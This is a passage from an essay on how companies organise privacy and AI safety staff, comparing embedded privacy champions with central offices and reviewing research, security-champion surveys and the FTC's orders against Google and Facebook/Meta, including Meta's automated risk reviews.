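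Design teams at a large financial services firm worked differently. Each included a specialist in risk and security and a manager who knew people in other departments. One team also had a colleague with a background in finance, who told the engineers how and when people like him used the product and got them to change the design. Waldman suggests that a privacy specialist on the team could have the same kind of influence. That seems reasonable, although the finance expert was helping the engineers make a product that customers would like. A privacy specialist might have to tell them to collect less data than the business wanted, which is harder to say to colleagues.

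High turnover made the problem worse at many companies. An embedded specialist needs time to learn the product and win the team's trust, and a team that keeps losing members has to start again. AI developers that reorganise their safety staff every few months would have the same problem.

### Impact assessments on a small chart

Waldman next studied the growing privacy compliance industry. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, attended product demonstrations and read the industry's literature. He argued that training sessions, audits and paper trails were passing for real protection. For his book *Industry Unbound* (2021) he also observed work inside technology companies.

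Solove's *Ari Waldman Interview* describes some of what Waldman saw inside companies. At two companies, the privacy impact assessment had shrunk to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. One of the companies told engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box, which recorded that their work posed no privacy risk. The lawyers and privacy professionals who had written the form said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

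The federal officials had described an assessment in which a specialist and a project team worked through a design together several times. At the company with the "no" boxes, the specialist only wrote the form, and the engineer filled it in alone. The company had moved the task into the product team but not the expertise. It might still have been able to tell a regulator truthfully that it assessed every product.

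Every privacy professional Waldman spoke to described the assessments as a way to find risks to the company, such as a lawsuit or an investigation, although they were supposed to find risks to consumers. Longer forms would not have fixed this. The two kinds of risk overlap when a harmful product is likely to get the company sued. But if users are unlikely ever to discover the harm, an assessment can correctly find little risk to the company. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a model's chance of causing a scandal as a measure of its danger.

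Many large companies bought much of this work from vendors. The vendors sold standard forms that were more than half complete, and compliance staff filled in a few details. Software could keep the required records while engineers continued to design products that collected more data.

Waldman also spent more than a week with the privacy team at a medium-sized technology company. The team was busy and had produced many policies, reports and reviews. He found that almost all of them were about giving users more choices. One review of the company's products, which the team called comprehensive, covered only privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. Yet when team members explained why they went into privacy work, they talked about much more than choice. When he asked them about the difference, some answered that readable policies increased trust.

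A researcher who had only interviewed this team might have given an account much like Bamberger and Mulligan's. Waldman reached a different view because he also read the team's work. Bamberger and Mulligan collected documents too, but organisation charts and training materials mostly show how a programme is meant to operate. Waldman does not name the companies, so readers cannot easily check his account either.

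### How far the two accounts conflict

In 2018 Waldman accepted that many privacy officers were working hard, but asked whether their ideas had reached the people who designed products. He did not think he was contradicting Bamberger and Mulligan. His remedies included closer contact between departments, more stable teams and executives who made privacy a priority.

By 2021 Waldman had given up on internal programmes. He told Solove that "the very approach is flawed", because companies built to profit from data co-opt even sincere privacy staff. He wanted regulators to have access to internal documents, monitor companies continuously and impose tough penalties. Solove thinks privacy programmes are generally a good thing, but he accepted that they have serious shortcomings and that Waldman's criticisms need an answer.

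Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking people at different levels. The officer with 20 full-time privacy staff had 300 more in the business units. If the company had 30,000 employees, it would have about one privacy person for every 94 employees, or one for every twelve teams of eight. The officer could truthfully describe a network that covered the whole company even if an engineer there had worked for a year without meeting anyone from it.

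Bamberger and Mulligan chose to speak to engineers who were responsible for carrying out privacy policy, so these engineers were more likely than most to know the privacy staff. Waldman's engineers had a limited view too. If a privacy officer persuaded an executive to drop an intrusive feature before anyone started to build it, the engineers might never hear about it, and they would correctly report that no privacy specialist had changed their design.

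The studies also covered privacy programmes of different quality, at different times. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the best programmes, while Waldman's interviewees included people from start-ups that had hardly thought about privacy. The interviews in *Privacy in Europe* took place between 2008 and 2012, several years before Waldman's. These differences don't explain the Google example as easily, since Google was a large company with a well-staffed privacy team, but that example relies on the memories of a few former employees.

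According to the publisher's summary of *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in more rule-bound countries drifted towards compliance processes. Waldman criticised the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a later law, for requiring procedures that companies can easily turn into box-ticking. Both accounts therefore suggest that an AI developer required by law to complete a safety assessment may treat it as a form to fill in. Bamberger and Mulligan think vaguer laws can strengthen privacy officers, but Waldman thinks such laws let companies set their own standard.

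They also disagree about whether a powerful officer and well-placed staff can overcome a company's financial interest in collecting data. Researchers could test this in a way neither project did. They could pick engineers at random from companies with admired privacy programmes, then follow a sample of products from first proposal to launch and record each change that privacy staff asked for.

### What the fieldwork shows about capture, expertise and release

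Interviews with admired privacy officers are a poor way to detect capture, because a captured officer would probably also describe the programme as a success. Waldman's evidence is more worrying, and it does not favour a separate office. Google's privacy team was largely isolated from product design, yet three former employees had the impression that it did not want to obstruct the designers, though one said he "can't say for sure" what the team wanted. If that impression was right, isolation had not made the team more willing to challenge designers.

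The privacy team at the medium-sized company may also have been captured, though nobody there seems to have acted in bad faith. It worked hard on the parts of privacy that burdened the business least. But a team that had not been captured might have written the same documents simply by following privacy law, much of which is about notice and consent. An AI safety team could likewise spend its time on tests that regulators ask for and that its company's models usually pass.

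The fieldwork supports embedding most clearly on expertise. Officers said that staff in the business units found problems early, and engineers without such colleagues said they had relied on intuition. One engineer at a sharing-economy company would have liked a checklist or a formal assessment but had never heard of one there. But a reviewer needs more than knowledge of how a system works. Two successive heads of Google's privacy team had doctorates in computer science and came from security. According to Waldman's interviewees, the team focused mainly on whether hackers could break into a product and less on what Google itself might do with the data. A safety team made up of cybersecurity experts could similarly protect an AI model from theft but overlook the harmful advice it gives to users.

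There is much less evidence about release decisions. Some of the companies Bamberger and Mulligan studied had privacy checkpoints that a project had to pass. But neither project counted the launches that privacy staff had delayed or stopped, and a required approval is worth little if the reviewer always gives it. Google's engineers had to submit their designs to the privacy team for review, and one engineer recalled that "they didn't stop us from doing our work".

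Waldman did find one large technology company where engineers fixed privacy problems and products that fell short of the company's standards could be delayed or cancelled. Its executives took privacy seriously. At another large company, whose executives did not, engineers struggled to say what privacy meant. He also cites a 2017 study by Oshrat Ayalon and colleagues, which found that a company's general attitude to privacy influenced designers more than formal policies or training did. Some engineers who took privacy seriously said that a regulator's order against their employer had changed attitudes from the chief executive down. Waldman's comparison covers only two companies, but it suggests that a privacy reviewer's power over a launch depends heavily on whether senior executives will accept a delay.

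Neither project measured whether users ended up with more privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for practices that experts admired and that research on organisations favoured. Waldman gave examples of badly designed products, such as an early version of Snapchat that left videos in unprotected storage on users' phones, but he did not link them to how those companies had organised their privacy staff. He later told Solove that the only way to judge a privacy programme is by its results. By that standard, the quality of a programme's paperwork does not show whether it kept harmful products off the market.

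## Interviews with privacy champions and responsible-AI staff

Many of the engineers Waldman interviewed had no privacy specialist on their team. Some teams have a privacy champion instead. Using a champion is one of the cheapest ways to embed privacy in a team, since the company doesn't have to hire anybody.

Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 12 champions in summer 2020 for *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*. They asked people in the industry to nominate colleagues who spoke up for users' privacy, reasoning that others should recognise a successful champion. All 12 worked full-time in software teams, and eight had an official title or role connected with privacy or security. People who saw the recruitment messages said they could more easily have named a security champion. Some asked whether a privacy officer or a lawyer would do, because they knew of nobody else at their company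 who dealt with privacy.

### How a champion works from day to day

Much of a privacy champion's work is conversation. One champion watched the company's chat channels for discussions of privacy and security and tried to "tactfully insert my opinions without steamrollering everything". Others gave short talks, ran workshops or raised the subject with colleagues over coffee.

Ten of the 12 also used design and code reviews. In a design review, the champion reads a team's plan before anyone builds it. In a code review, engineers check a colleague's finished code before adding it to the product. One champion began with basic questions, such as what user data passes through the service and what someone could learn from it. Champions thought open questions like these led to better discussions than a compliance checklist. Engineers who had to map where their data went sometimes realised they could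 build the feature from public data and avoid storing anything sensitive.

Some champions preferred to review a product before development. One said that more private ways to build a feature "never get implemented after the fact", because by then the team has moved on. Reviews also taught engineers more than the privacy training for new staff did, because engineers could apply the advice to a design they had to fix, while new employees might forget their training before they needed it.

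Eight of the champions said written guidance also helped. At one company, the experts agreed on a standard before advising anyone, so that engineers didn't get conflicting answers. But another champion found that most of the company's documentation was old and hard to search, and a third champion said the documents mainly pointed engineers to the right person to ask.

Seven champions built or used software tools to make privacy easier. A library of ready-made code, for instance, can offer engineers only the options that protect users' data. One champion described automated checks that prevented engineers from merging code with a serious vulnerability. Such checks provide a small amount of stop authority, even when nobody on the team wants to start an argument. However, most of the tools looked for security flaws, and a champion who wanted equivalent tools for privacy did not yet have them.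 An AI developer could automatically block a model in this way only if its staff had first agreed on a test and a failing score.

Champions also relied on senior managers. One said the chief executive, the chief legal officer and the head of product had all told staff that privacy mattered. Another wanted upper management to enforce privacy rules because developers "always go for the easy solution". Others thought engineers would treat rules as box-ticking unless someone explained the reasons. One warned against punishing or shaming developers, who might then concentrate on keeping their team out of trouble with the privacy team. A central office that punishes people for the problems they report may therefore hear about fewer of them.

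Tahaei and colleagues did not study capture, but their interviews suggest how a champion might become captured. A former privacy architect described working on a team's design and, in return, reducing the documents the team needed to pass a privacy audit. This made his help attractive and probably saved everyone time, but it also left the auditors with less evidence of their own and more dependent on his judgement. If he had come to see the product as the team did, the auditors would have been less likely to notice.

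When describing how they judged their own success, eight champions mentioned practical usefulness, which could include saving developers time. A champion who wants colleagues to find her useful has a reason not to raise an objection that would delay them by a month, even if she is right.

### What gets in the way

Eleven of the 12 champions had met indifference or hostility to privacy. One remembered colleagues saying, "Users don't care, nobody cares, why are you bothering me about this?" Nine described conflicts with other priorities, since protecting privacy can slow a product down, make it more expensive or delay its launch.

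Eight interviewees said that privacy was hard to measure. At one company, managers wanted to know how large a group each user should be hidden in so that nobody could pick out an individual from the data. A group of three would be easy to arrange, but a group of a hundred would be safer. The privacy champion's team tried to give them a number but couldn't. A manager in this position knows roughly how much a two-week delay will cost but has no figure for how much it will improve privacy. This is the measurement problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. AI safety staff face the same problem when they have to say how much help with a cyberattack is too much for a model to give.

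Half of the champions mentioned technical difficulty, and five mentioned poor communication between developers, managers and lawyers. One woman said colleagues could overlook her in meetings, so she sent her opinions to her director, who raised them for her. Although she had the knowledge and attended the meetings, her advice still depended on the director's willingness to repeat it.

Few champions received anything tangible for the work. One said that privacy work wasn't part of his job, which counted against him in decisions about pay and promotion. He had left a previous employer because he disagreed with how a project treated privacy. Resigning may have been the right choice for him, but the project lost someone who was willing to object.

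### Where a legal requirement gets lost

Privacy champions work inside the team, but in many companies privacy advice comes from an expert the engineers never meet. In *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (2024), Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues studied how that advice reaches the code. They interviewed ten software developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product owners and project managers. Each interviewee talked through some realistic instructions: control who can access a database table, delete data after a maximum period, and keep certain data out of advertising.

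A privacy expert usually starts the process by collecting a description of the product, often through a questionnaire, and writing requirements based on the law. The expert sends these requirements to a coordinator, who forwards them to the developers. Nineteen of the 20 experts and developers said they often communicated through someone in a leadership position. The coordinators generally knew software better than privacy law.

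A requirement can become unclear before anyone writes code. Six coordinators couldn't tell what "access control" required them to build, and seven developers wanted a clearer definition. They needed to know which people should have access, what those people could do with the data, and whether the limits applied to the whole table or parts of it. One coordinator often had to get a legal question of about ten words broken down into five or six simpler questions.

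One coordinator noticed that a company can delete old data, such as a customer's form, as instructed and then bring it back by restoring its systems from a backup. A lawyer could read the company's deletion policy and think it was lawful, while a developer could delete the form from the live database and think the job was done. Someone has to know about both the legal deadline and the backups to see that the data is still there.

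Some instructions are sent to people who can't carry them out. Seven developers would not have expected to receive the advertising requirement, because they had no control over advertising.

Mistakes like these would matter less if someone checked the finished product. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them whether the developers had met the requirements, and five said they lacked the technical skills to check for themselves. Five described having no process for checking. One said of the requirements, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it". A developer who had worked with larger organisations had never seen one do a proper formal assessment after the product was built. A company can therefore analyse the law correctly, write down the requirement, and still sell a product that breaks the law without anyone there knowing.

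Seven developers knew little about the privacy law they were responsible for following. Five talked about security when the researchers asked about privacy, as some of Waldman's engineers had. The experts knew the difference, but many could not read the code. Seating a lawyer with the engineers would help with questions about what privacy means, but the lawyer would still need someone else to check the software.

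How often developers and privacy experts talked depended partly on how the company had hired the expert. Outside experts often wrote the requirements and were then unavailable for questions. At other companies, developers could comment on the requirements document, and at some they met with the experts to discuss the design. Six experts said developers saw them as a disruption, and one called themselves "the enemy". Nine interviewees, from all the groups, mentioned an experienced colleague who took on privacy within the development team. At one company this was an engineer who had previously worked at a large data company.

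Horstmann and colleagues recruited on Upwork, a website for freelancers. Freelance and part-time developers complained more often than full-time employees about missing context and unclear tasks, so the sample may overstate how isolated developers usually are. Fifteen of the 31 developers they invited declined, compared with two of the 12 privacy experts. The developers who agreed were probably more interested in privacy than most, but they still struggled with the requirements.

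An AI developer could lose a safety requirement in the same way. Suppose a biologist in a central unit writes that a model must not give meaningful help to someone making a pathogen. A project manager forwards this to an engineer, who has to decide which questions to ask the model and which answers count as meaningful help. If the biologist never sees the questions, the model might pass a test that she would have rejected.

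### Who can get a design changed

Knowing about a problem is of limited use to someone who cannot get it fixed. Studies of software workers disagree about how often workers cannot get known problems fixed, and the differences seem to depend on the workers' jobs and what they ask for.

For *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), Iwaya, Babar and Rashid interviewed 30 practitioners from 29 companies, many of them outside Europe and North America. Only six had security or privacy among their main tasks, but 24 had started discussions about privacy at work, and 17 described solving a privacy problem themselves. Only two said they knew about privacy issues but lacked the power to make the changes. One practitioner had resigned out of frustration at being unable to make such changes. Eight either acted as informal privacy champions or had colleagues who did, and three more held the role officially.

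The 12 designers whom Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed for *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* had much less influence. They designed what users see and do in a product, and they already cared about privacy. One said that designers could make suggestions, but "if it's turned down, it's turned down". Another thought the chance of having an impact in a big company was "like zero". Junior designers often received instructions from senior colleagues and were not expected to discuss privacy.

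Part of the difference may come from who builds the product. A software engineer decides many details while writing the code, such as whether to record a user's location, and may not need anyone's permission to leave it out. A designer hands a plan to developers, and one designer said she could protect users in what appeared on the screen but couldn't control what developers did with the data behind it. Developers also rejected designs because a technical component required more data than the designer wanted to collect.

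People may also feel more powerful when their requests demand less of the company. Iwaya and colleagues found that encryption was very common at these companies, while other privacy protections were less common. Companies have their own reasons to encrypt data, so engineers who propose it will often succeed. The designers wanted changes such as shorter forms and less tracking, which can reduce revenue. Similarly, an AI safety engineer might get every request for better monitoring approved but lose the only argument about delaying a launch.

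Taking the problem to a manager worked for some people. In Iwaya and colleagues' study, one practitioner told a team leader about a privacy issue, and the leader planned a fix with the team and later told other teams about it. But in the study by Yao and colleagues, a designer's company sent recruitment emails with no way to unsubscribe, and the team leader knew but did nothing. The designer began to push back after learning that people in some countries could sue over such emails. At an online shop, a dispute over a cookie notice went to senior management, who told the team to do only the minimum.

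As in Waldman's comparison of two companies, much depended on senior executives. Embedded staff gain from appealing to a higher body only if its members care more about the problem than the team's manager does.

A few practitioners had some protection when they objected. One had an employment contract that protected people who acted against the company's interests for ethical values such as privacy. Another had refused to build a feature because a customer wanted excessive data and wouldn't explain why. These examples are encouraging, but they concern individual features. Neither study counted how often a privacy objection had delayed or stopped a release.

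### Staff responsible for AI ethics

Technology companies have also given employees the job of raising ethical problems with AI, and these employees describe many of the same obstacles. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley who handled ethical questions for their companies, whom they called "ethics owners". They argued that ethics owners had to work within beliefs already common in the industry. Engineers trusted talented people like themselves to make good decisions, expected technology to solve the problems it created, and let the market limit what the company could afford to do.

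For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked practitioners how their organisations helped or hindered responsible-AI work. Much of the work was improvised, and companies often acted only after outside pressure. Some people did it on top of their official jobs and got little credit in performance reviews, and privacy champions made almost the same complaint.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics before product launches, and they found it hard to express ethics in the metrics that companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also separated them from colleagues whose knowledge and help they needed. The researchers concluded that people who raised ethical problems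 took a large personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

The personal risk of objecting to a launch matters for the choice between embedded and central safety staff. If an objection delays a launch by a month, the benefit goes to strangers who will never know about it, while the person who objected may lose a promotion. A separate reporting line could reduce that risk if the central manager rewards people for objecting, but it would not restore the working relationships that a reorganisation breaks.

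*The Perils of Agency* (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had worked on AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf. The researchers asked what risks the developers noticed and whether they were motivated and able to address them. IBM had an internal AI ethics board and software for governing AI, but the study did not directly assess how well these covered the risks particular to agents.

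*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked developers of AI-based software about "AI safety". They talked about false answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable software. The list was sensible for the products they worked on, but it left out the risk that a capable model could help someone commit a serious crime. If a company asked these developers to volunteer as safety champions, some of them might do excellent work on reliability but never look for the product's most dangerous uses.

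The specialists who test leading companies' models for catastrophic risks may have more influence than privacy champions or ethics staff, because they have more relevant training and, in some companies, a formal role in assessing a release. But they also work on more expensive products, and may find it much harder to get a release delayed.

### Goodwill, spare time and one helpful manager

A privacy champion hears about problems early because her colleagues treat her as one of them, so she has to avoid annoying them too often. If she objects to every design, they may stop asking for her opinion, and she will learn about the next product when it is nearly finished. She has to decide which objections are worth the loss of goodwill, and the most important ones may annoy her colleagues the most.

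She also has little time. Suppose she spends half a day a week on privacy, in a team of ten people who each work 40 hours. That is four hours out of 400, or 1% of the team's time. The team can produce new designs much faster than she can review them, and she is likely to lose her half-day whenever a deadline approaches. Opdenbusch (2025) lists lack of time, conflicting responsibilities and missing support from management among the problems that can arise with security champions.

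Champions often depend on one person's support. One woman's director repeated her opinions in meetings, and she would have had to start again if the director had left. A company can reduce this dependence by giving champions paid hours for the work, counting it towards promotion and letting them report to a central manager as well as their own. Each of these changes makes the champion more like a professional safety specialist and the arrangement more expensive.

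Outsiders can find it hard to tell a powerless champion, who raises problems but is overruled, from a captured one, who raises very few, because neither stops many releases. A central unit could tell them apart by asking champions to record their objections, including those their managers rejected. But champions would have to trust the unit not to use the record against their colleagues.

The interviews show how this dependence works, but not how common it is or whether champions make products safer. The samples are small, people who agree to talk about privacy are unusually likely to care about it, and champions who gave up on the role are hard to find. Almost none of the studies compare teams that have a champion with teams that don't.

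### Do security champions make a difference?

Research on security champions comes closer to such a comparison. Many companies have a group of security specialists, either central or spread across the business. *Exploring the Shift* describes companies that add a "satellite" of interested developers and testers, who work in the development teams and often act as champions.

The largest comparison comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey that scores companies by their software security activities. Synopsys' *BSIMM trends and recommendations* reports that in the 14th edition, firms with a champions programme scored 25% higher on average than firms without one. In the next edition, which covered 121 firms, about 90% of the top-scoring fifth had champions, compared with about a third of the bottom fifth, according to Information Security Buzz.

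These differences are large, but the scores count activities, not the flaws that remain in the software. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* also notes that firms with high scores tend to have older security programmes. Older programmes have had more time to add activities and recruit champions.

Programme age could make champions appear to increase the number of activities even if they have no effect. Suppose half the firms have old programmes with 50 activities each, and half have young programmes with 30. If 80% of the old programmes and 30% of the young ones have champions, firms with champions would average about 44.5 activities and firms without them about 34.4. That 29% difference would be due entirely to programme age.

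A study within one company avoids some of this problem. Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed a large online retailer that appointed champions in its five software development teams. They scored each team's security practices and held 15 interviews with champions and developers. The teams adopted widely different practices. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but they agreed that the company's security experts and managers had given them too little support.

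All five teams belonged to the same company, so the age of its security programme can't explain the differences between them. But five teams are too few to separate the champion's influence from everything else that varied, such as the product or the team's manager. The study gives good reason to doubt that appointing champions is enough by itself, but it can't show how the same teams would have done without them.

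Training can change what champions do, but it can also teach them the wrong things. In *Caring Not Scaring*, Menges, Hielscher and colleagues (2023) evaluated a workshop that prepared apprentices to become security champions. They used interviews, surveys and observation before, during and after it. The workshop influenced the apprentices' behaviour, but the outside experts who taught it gave some outdated or incorrect information and recommended things that the company's security policies forbade. If every champion at a company attends the same course, one mistake by the teacher can spread to every team, which Sagan would call a common-mode error.

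Security champions can have quite different jobs, even within one company. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* surveyed 73 champions at a large Norwegian software house, interviewed 11 people there, and found notable differences in their motivations and in how they described their tasks. Comparing teams only by whether they have a champion would not distinguish someone who reviews every design from someone who forwards a monthly newsletter.

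A company that planned to introduce champions anyway could learn more by choosing at random which teams got them first. For six months, it could compare the two groups on problems found before release, problems customers found afterwards, and the number of launches changed as a result. It would also need to record how many hours each champion had for the work and whether the team's manager had agreed to those hours.

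## Regulators' records of mandated privacy programmes

A privacy champion depends on her employer's goodwill, but a regulator can order a company to set up a privacy programme. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered Google and Facebook to do this, and its later cases against them give some idea of how the programmes worked.

### The first orders

In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built into its email service. The FTC alleged that Google had used people's email data in ways it had promised not to, and the company settled in 2011. For the first time, an FTC settlement required a comprehensive privacy programme. Google had to put named employees in charge, identify privacy risks in its products, design controls for those risks and test the controls. An outside assessor would report on the programme every two years for 20 years.

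Facebook agreed to a similar order, which became final in 2012. The FTC had alleged that outside app developers could get information that users thought they had restricted, and that photos and videos stayed accessible after people deleted their accounts. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* summarises the 2012 order, which barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy. The 2012 order also required the company to get users' express consent before sharing data beyond their settings, and to run a privacy programme with independent assessments. Neither company's order gave the privacy staff or the assessor stop authority.

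Both companies were soon in trouble with regulators again. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser with advertising cookies after telling them it would not. Google was also under its order for most of the period Waldman's interviewees described, when its privacy team cleared products at the end of the design process.

The US Justice Department sued Facebook in 2019, alleging that it had misled users about how much they could control their data and what outside developers could see, and that its privacy programme was not reasonably designed to deal with the risks. The best-known failure involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of users through another developer's personality quiz. Facebook learned about this in December 2015, but its assessor, PwC, still reported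 that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017.

PwC may have done everything the order required. Facebook designed its own controls, and an assessor can truthfully report that a company follows its controls even if none of them covers the worst risk. The programme may have been symbolic compliance, but a programme run in good faith that overlooked a serious risk could have received the same report.

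### What the 2019 order added

Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a much more demanding order in July 2019, which took effect in April 2020. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement.

Facebook now had to review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy risks before introducing it, and record how it would address them. According to JD Supra, the evaluations of new products went to the outside assessor and a board committee, and to the FTC on request. Facebook's own staff still did the reviewing. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, which covers 2024, describes a group of privacy experts who decide what a team must change before launch. If the team disagrees, the dispute goes to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who makes the final decision. The reviewers can therefore force senior managers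 to consider their objections.

The board committee gives the privacy staff some protection from Zuckerberg. Removing a committee member takes two-thirds of the voting shares, more than he controls, according to an FTC statement (2019). The committee must also discuss privacy risks with the assessor without management present. It approves the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them, the FTC explained. Zuckerberg therefore can't fire a compliance officer for objecting to a product, although he can still overrule the objection.

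Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order. A false certificate exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties. A compliance officer can refuse to sign, which gives her some leverage even without a veto. Personal liability also gives Zuckerberg a reason to ask what his privacy staff have found.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, spent heavily on the new programme. Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) put the total since 2019 at $5.5 billion and the privacy teams at more than 3,000 people. Meta (2025) reported $8 billion and, again, more than 3,000 people. Some of them worked in privacy teams inside the product groups, so a regulator's order for a central programme had produced a central function with embedded staff. The figures are Meta's own, and they measure spending and staffing rather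 than whether the programme caught the most serious problems.

### The FTC's allegations in 2023

The 2019 order also required the assessor to start collecting and testing evidence itself instead of relying mainly on what managers said. Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti, with the approval of the FTC and the Justice Department. Protiviti's first report, covering the six months to April 2021, found that the main elements of an effective programme were in place but varied in maturity, and that the company still had substantial work to do.

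In May 2023 the FTC relied largely on this report to accuse Meta of failing to run an effective programme. It listed weaknesses in areas including risk assessment, product reviews, incident handling and oversight of outside developers. It considered the problems with developers particularly significant because developers' access to data had led to its earlier case. The FTC redacted most of the details in the public version, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how bad the product reviews were.

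The FTC also described software faults that caused Facebook to break its promises to users. Messenger Kids was supposed to let children talk only to contacts their parents had approved. But from June 2018 to July 2019, a child who started a group chat on an Android device could bring together people who were not approved to talk to each other. Facebook had also promised to stop giving an app new data about anyone who had not used it for 90 days, but some apps continued to receive this data until June 2020.

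A reviewer who read the plans for either feature would probably have liked them, because both features were meant to protect users. Only a test of the finished software would have revealed the faults, and several of the privacy experts in Horstmann and colleagues' study lacked the skills to run one. The faults began under Facebook's first order, before the company had to review every product, so they are mainly evidence about the earlier programme. Meta has since started checking that engineers built the protections they agreed with reviewers.

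The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from children's and teenagers' data. It also proposed to bar the company from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps or weaknesses. This would have given the assessor something close to the authority to stop any release at the company. A weakness in staff training could have delayed a feature that had nothing wrong with it, and an assessor with that much power would have faced great pressure to declare the programme sound.

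### Meta's reply

Meta (2024) argued that the FTC had misread the assessor's report. The report covered the first six months of a 20-year order, and the assessor had never concluded that Meta had failed to set up the required programme. The company also submitted reports from two experts. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that the number of gaps is not a useful sign of whether a compliance programme works. Larry Thompson, who had been the government's compliance monitor at Volkswagen, thought the findings were to be expected at such a large and complex company.

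Meta also said most of the gaps concerned things the order did not specifically require. For example, the order required privacy training for employees, but Meta had extended the training to interns and contract workers, and the assessor judged the training by this higher standard. One of the problems with outside developers concerned monitoring that Meta did not have to complete until October 2021, six months after the period the report covered. According to Meta, the assessor later confirmed that the company had fixed all the problems. Meta had found and reported the software faults itself, and it said the FTC had not shown that any of the gaps harmed users.

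Meta has a good point about counting gaps. A strict assessor will find more of them than a lenient one, and a company that sets itself extra rules will break more rules. If a regulator punishes a company for every gap in an honest report, the company has reason to look for a gentler assessor and set itself fewer rules. One of the privacy champions warned about a similar effect when companies punish developers for privacy mistakes. Meta's argument about harm is weaker, because a privacy programme is meant to reduce risk before anyone gets hurt, and people often don't find out that a company has misused their data.

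The FTC has spent more than three years trying to strengthen Meta's privacy programme, and no court has decided whether the agency's allegations about the programme are true. Meta argues that only the federal court that approved the settlement can change it. An appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that the two sides were still arguing about jurisdiction in November 2026.

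### What a violation on the record is worth

A state case produced stronger findings about Facebook's conduct. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The lies concerned data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the company's investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. Digital Journal's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026) reported that the company had already agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 other states.

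Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told* reports a former Facebook employee's testimony that executives were angry about the cost of the investigation of app developers, and that this anger and the pressure to finish weakened the work. This is only one person's account, but it describes investigators whose work depended on executives who wanted it to end. Facebook was already under an FTC order to run a privacy programme at the time.

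Enforcement records like these are good evidence that a company can have a privacy programme and an outside assessor and still break its promises. They can't show how many violations the programme prevented, because regulators don't open cases about features that a company dropped. Suppose two companies each plan 100 features that would break the law. One company's privacy office stops 90 of them, and the other's stops none. If the regulator discovers five violations at each company, both will have the same number on record.

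### Automating the reviews

Meta had to review every change, which came to an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Meta's *Privacy progress update*, a later version of the same page, gives a figure of 1,800. At that rate, a board committee that met once a quarter would have about 5,400 new reviews to oversee at each meeting and could look closely at very few of them.

In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which cover privacy, harm to children and the spread of false information. People had previously done almost all of them. If the 90% applied evenly to Meta's 1,800 monthly reviews, people would assess about 180. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them before launch.

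Former employees objected to Meta's plan to replace humans with AI in assessing privacy risks. One called the plan "self-defeating", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* quoted a former executive who said that launching more products faster with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, a former director at Meta, warned in Fortune (2025) against taking automation too far.

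Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle complex cases, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Products in the EU would go through a separate process. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy privacy chief, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people remained in control and AI made parts of the process more efficient.

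Much depends on who decides that a product is low-risk. If Meta's experts have already settled how to handle a common feature, software can apply their decision, perhaps more consistently than a tired reviewer. But a product that looks routine on a questionnaire may contain something new, and the people describing it want to launch it. At one of the companies Waldman studied, engineers had learned to answer "no" to every question. Software that processes only the form would probably miss a wrong answer that a reviewer might notice by talking to the team.

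Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation in October 2025, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Its chief privacy officer for products, Michel Protti, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. By March 2026 the company had expanded its privacy reviews into a risk review that also covered safety and security. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI now did "a first pass" in most cases and that experts checked its work. He wanted manual processes to become the fallback.

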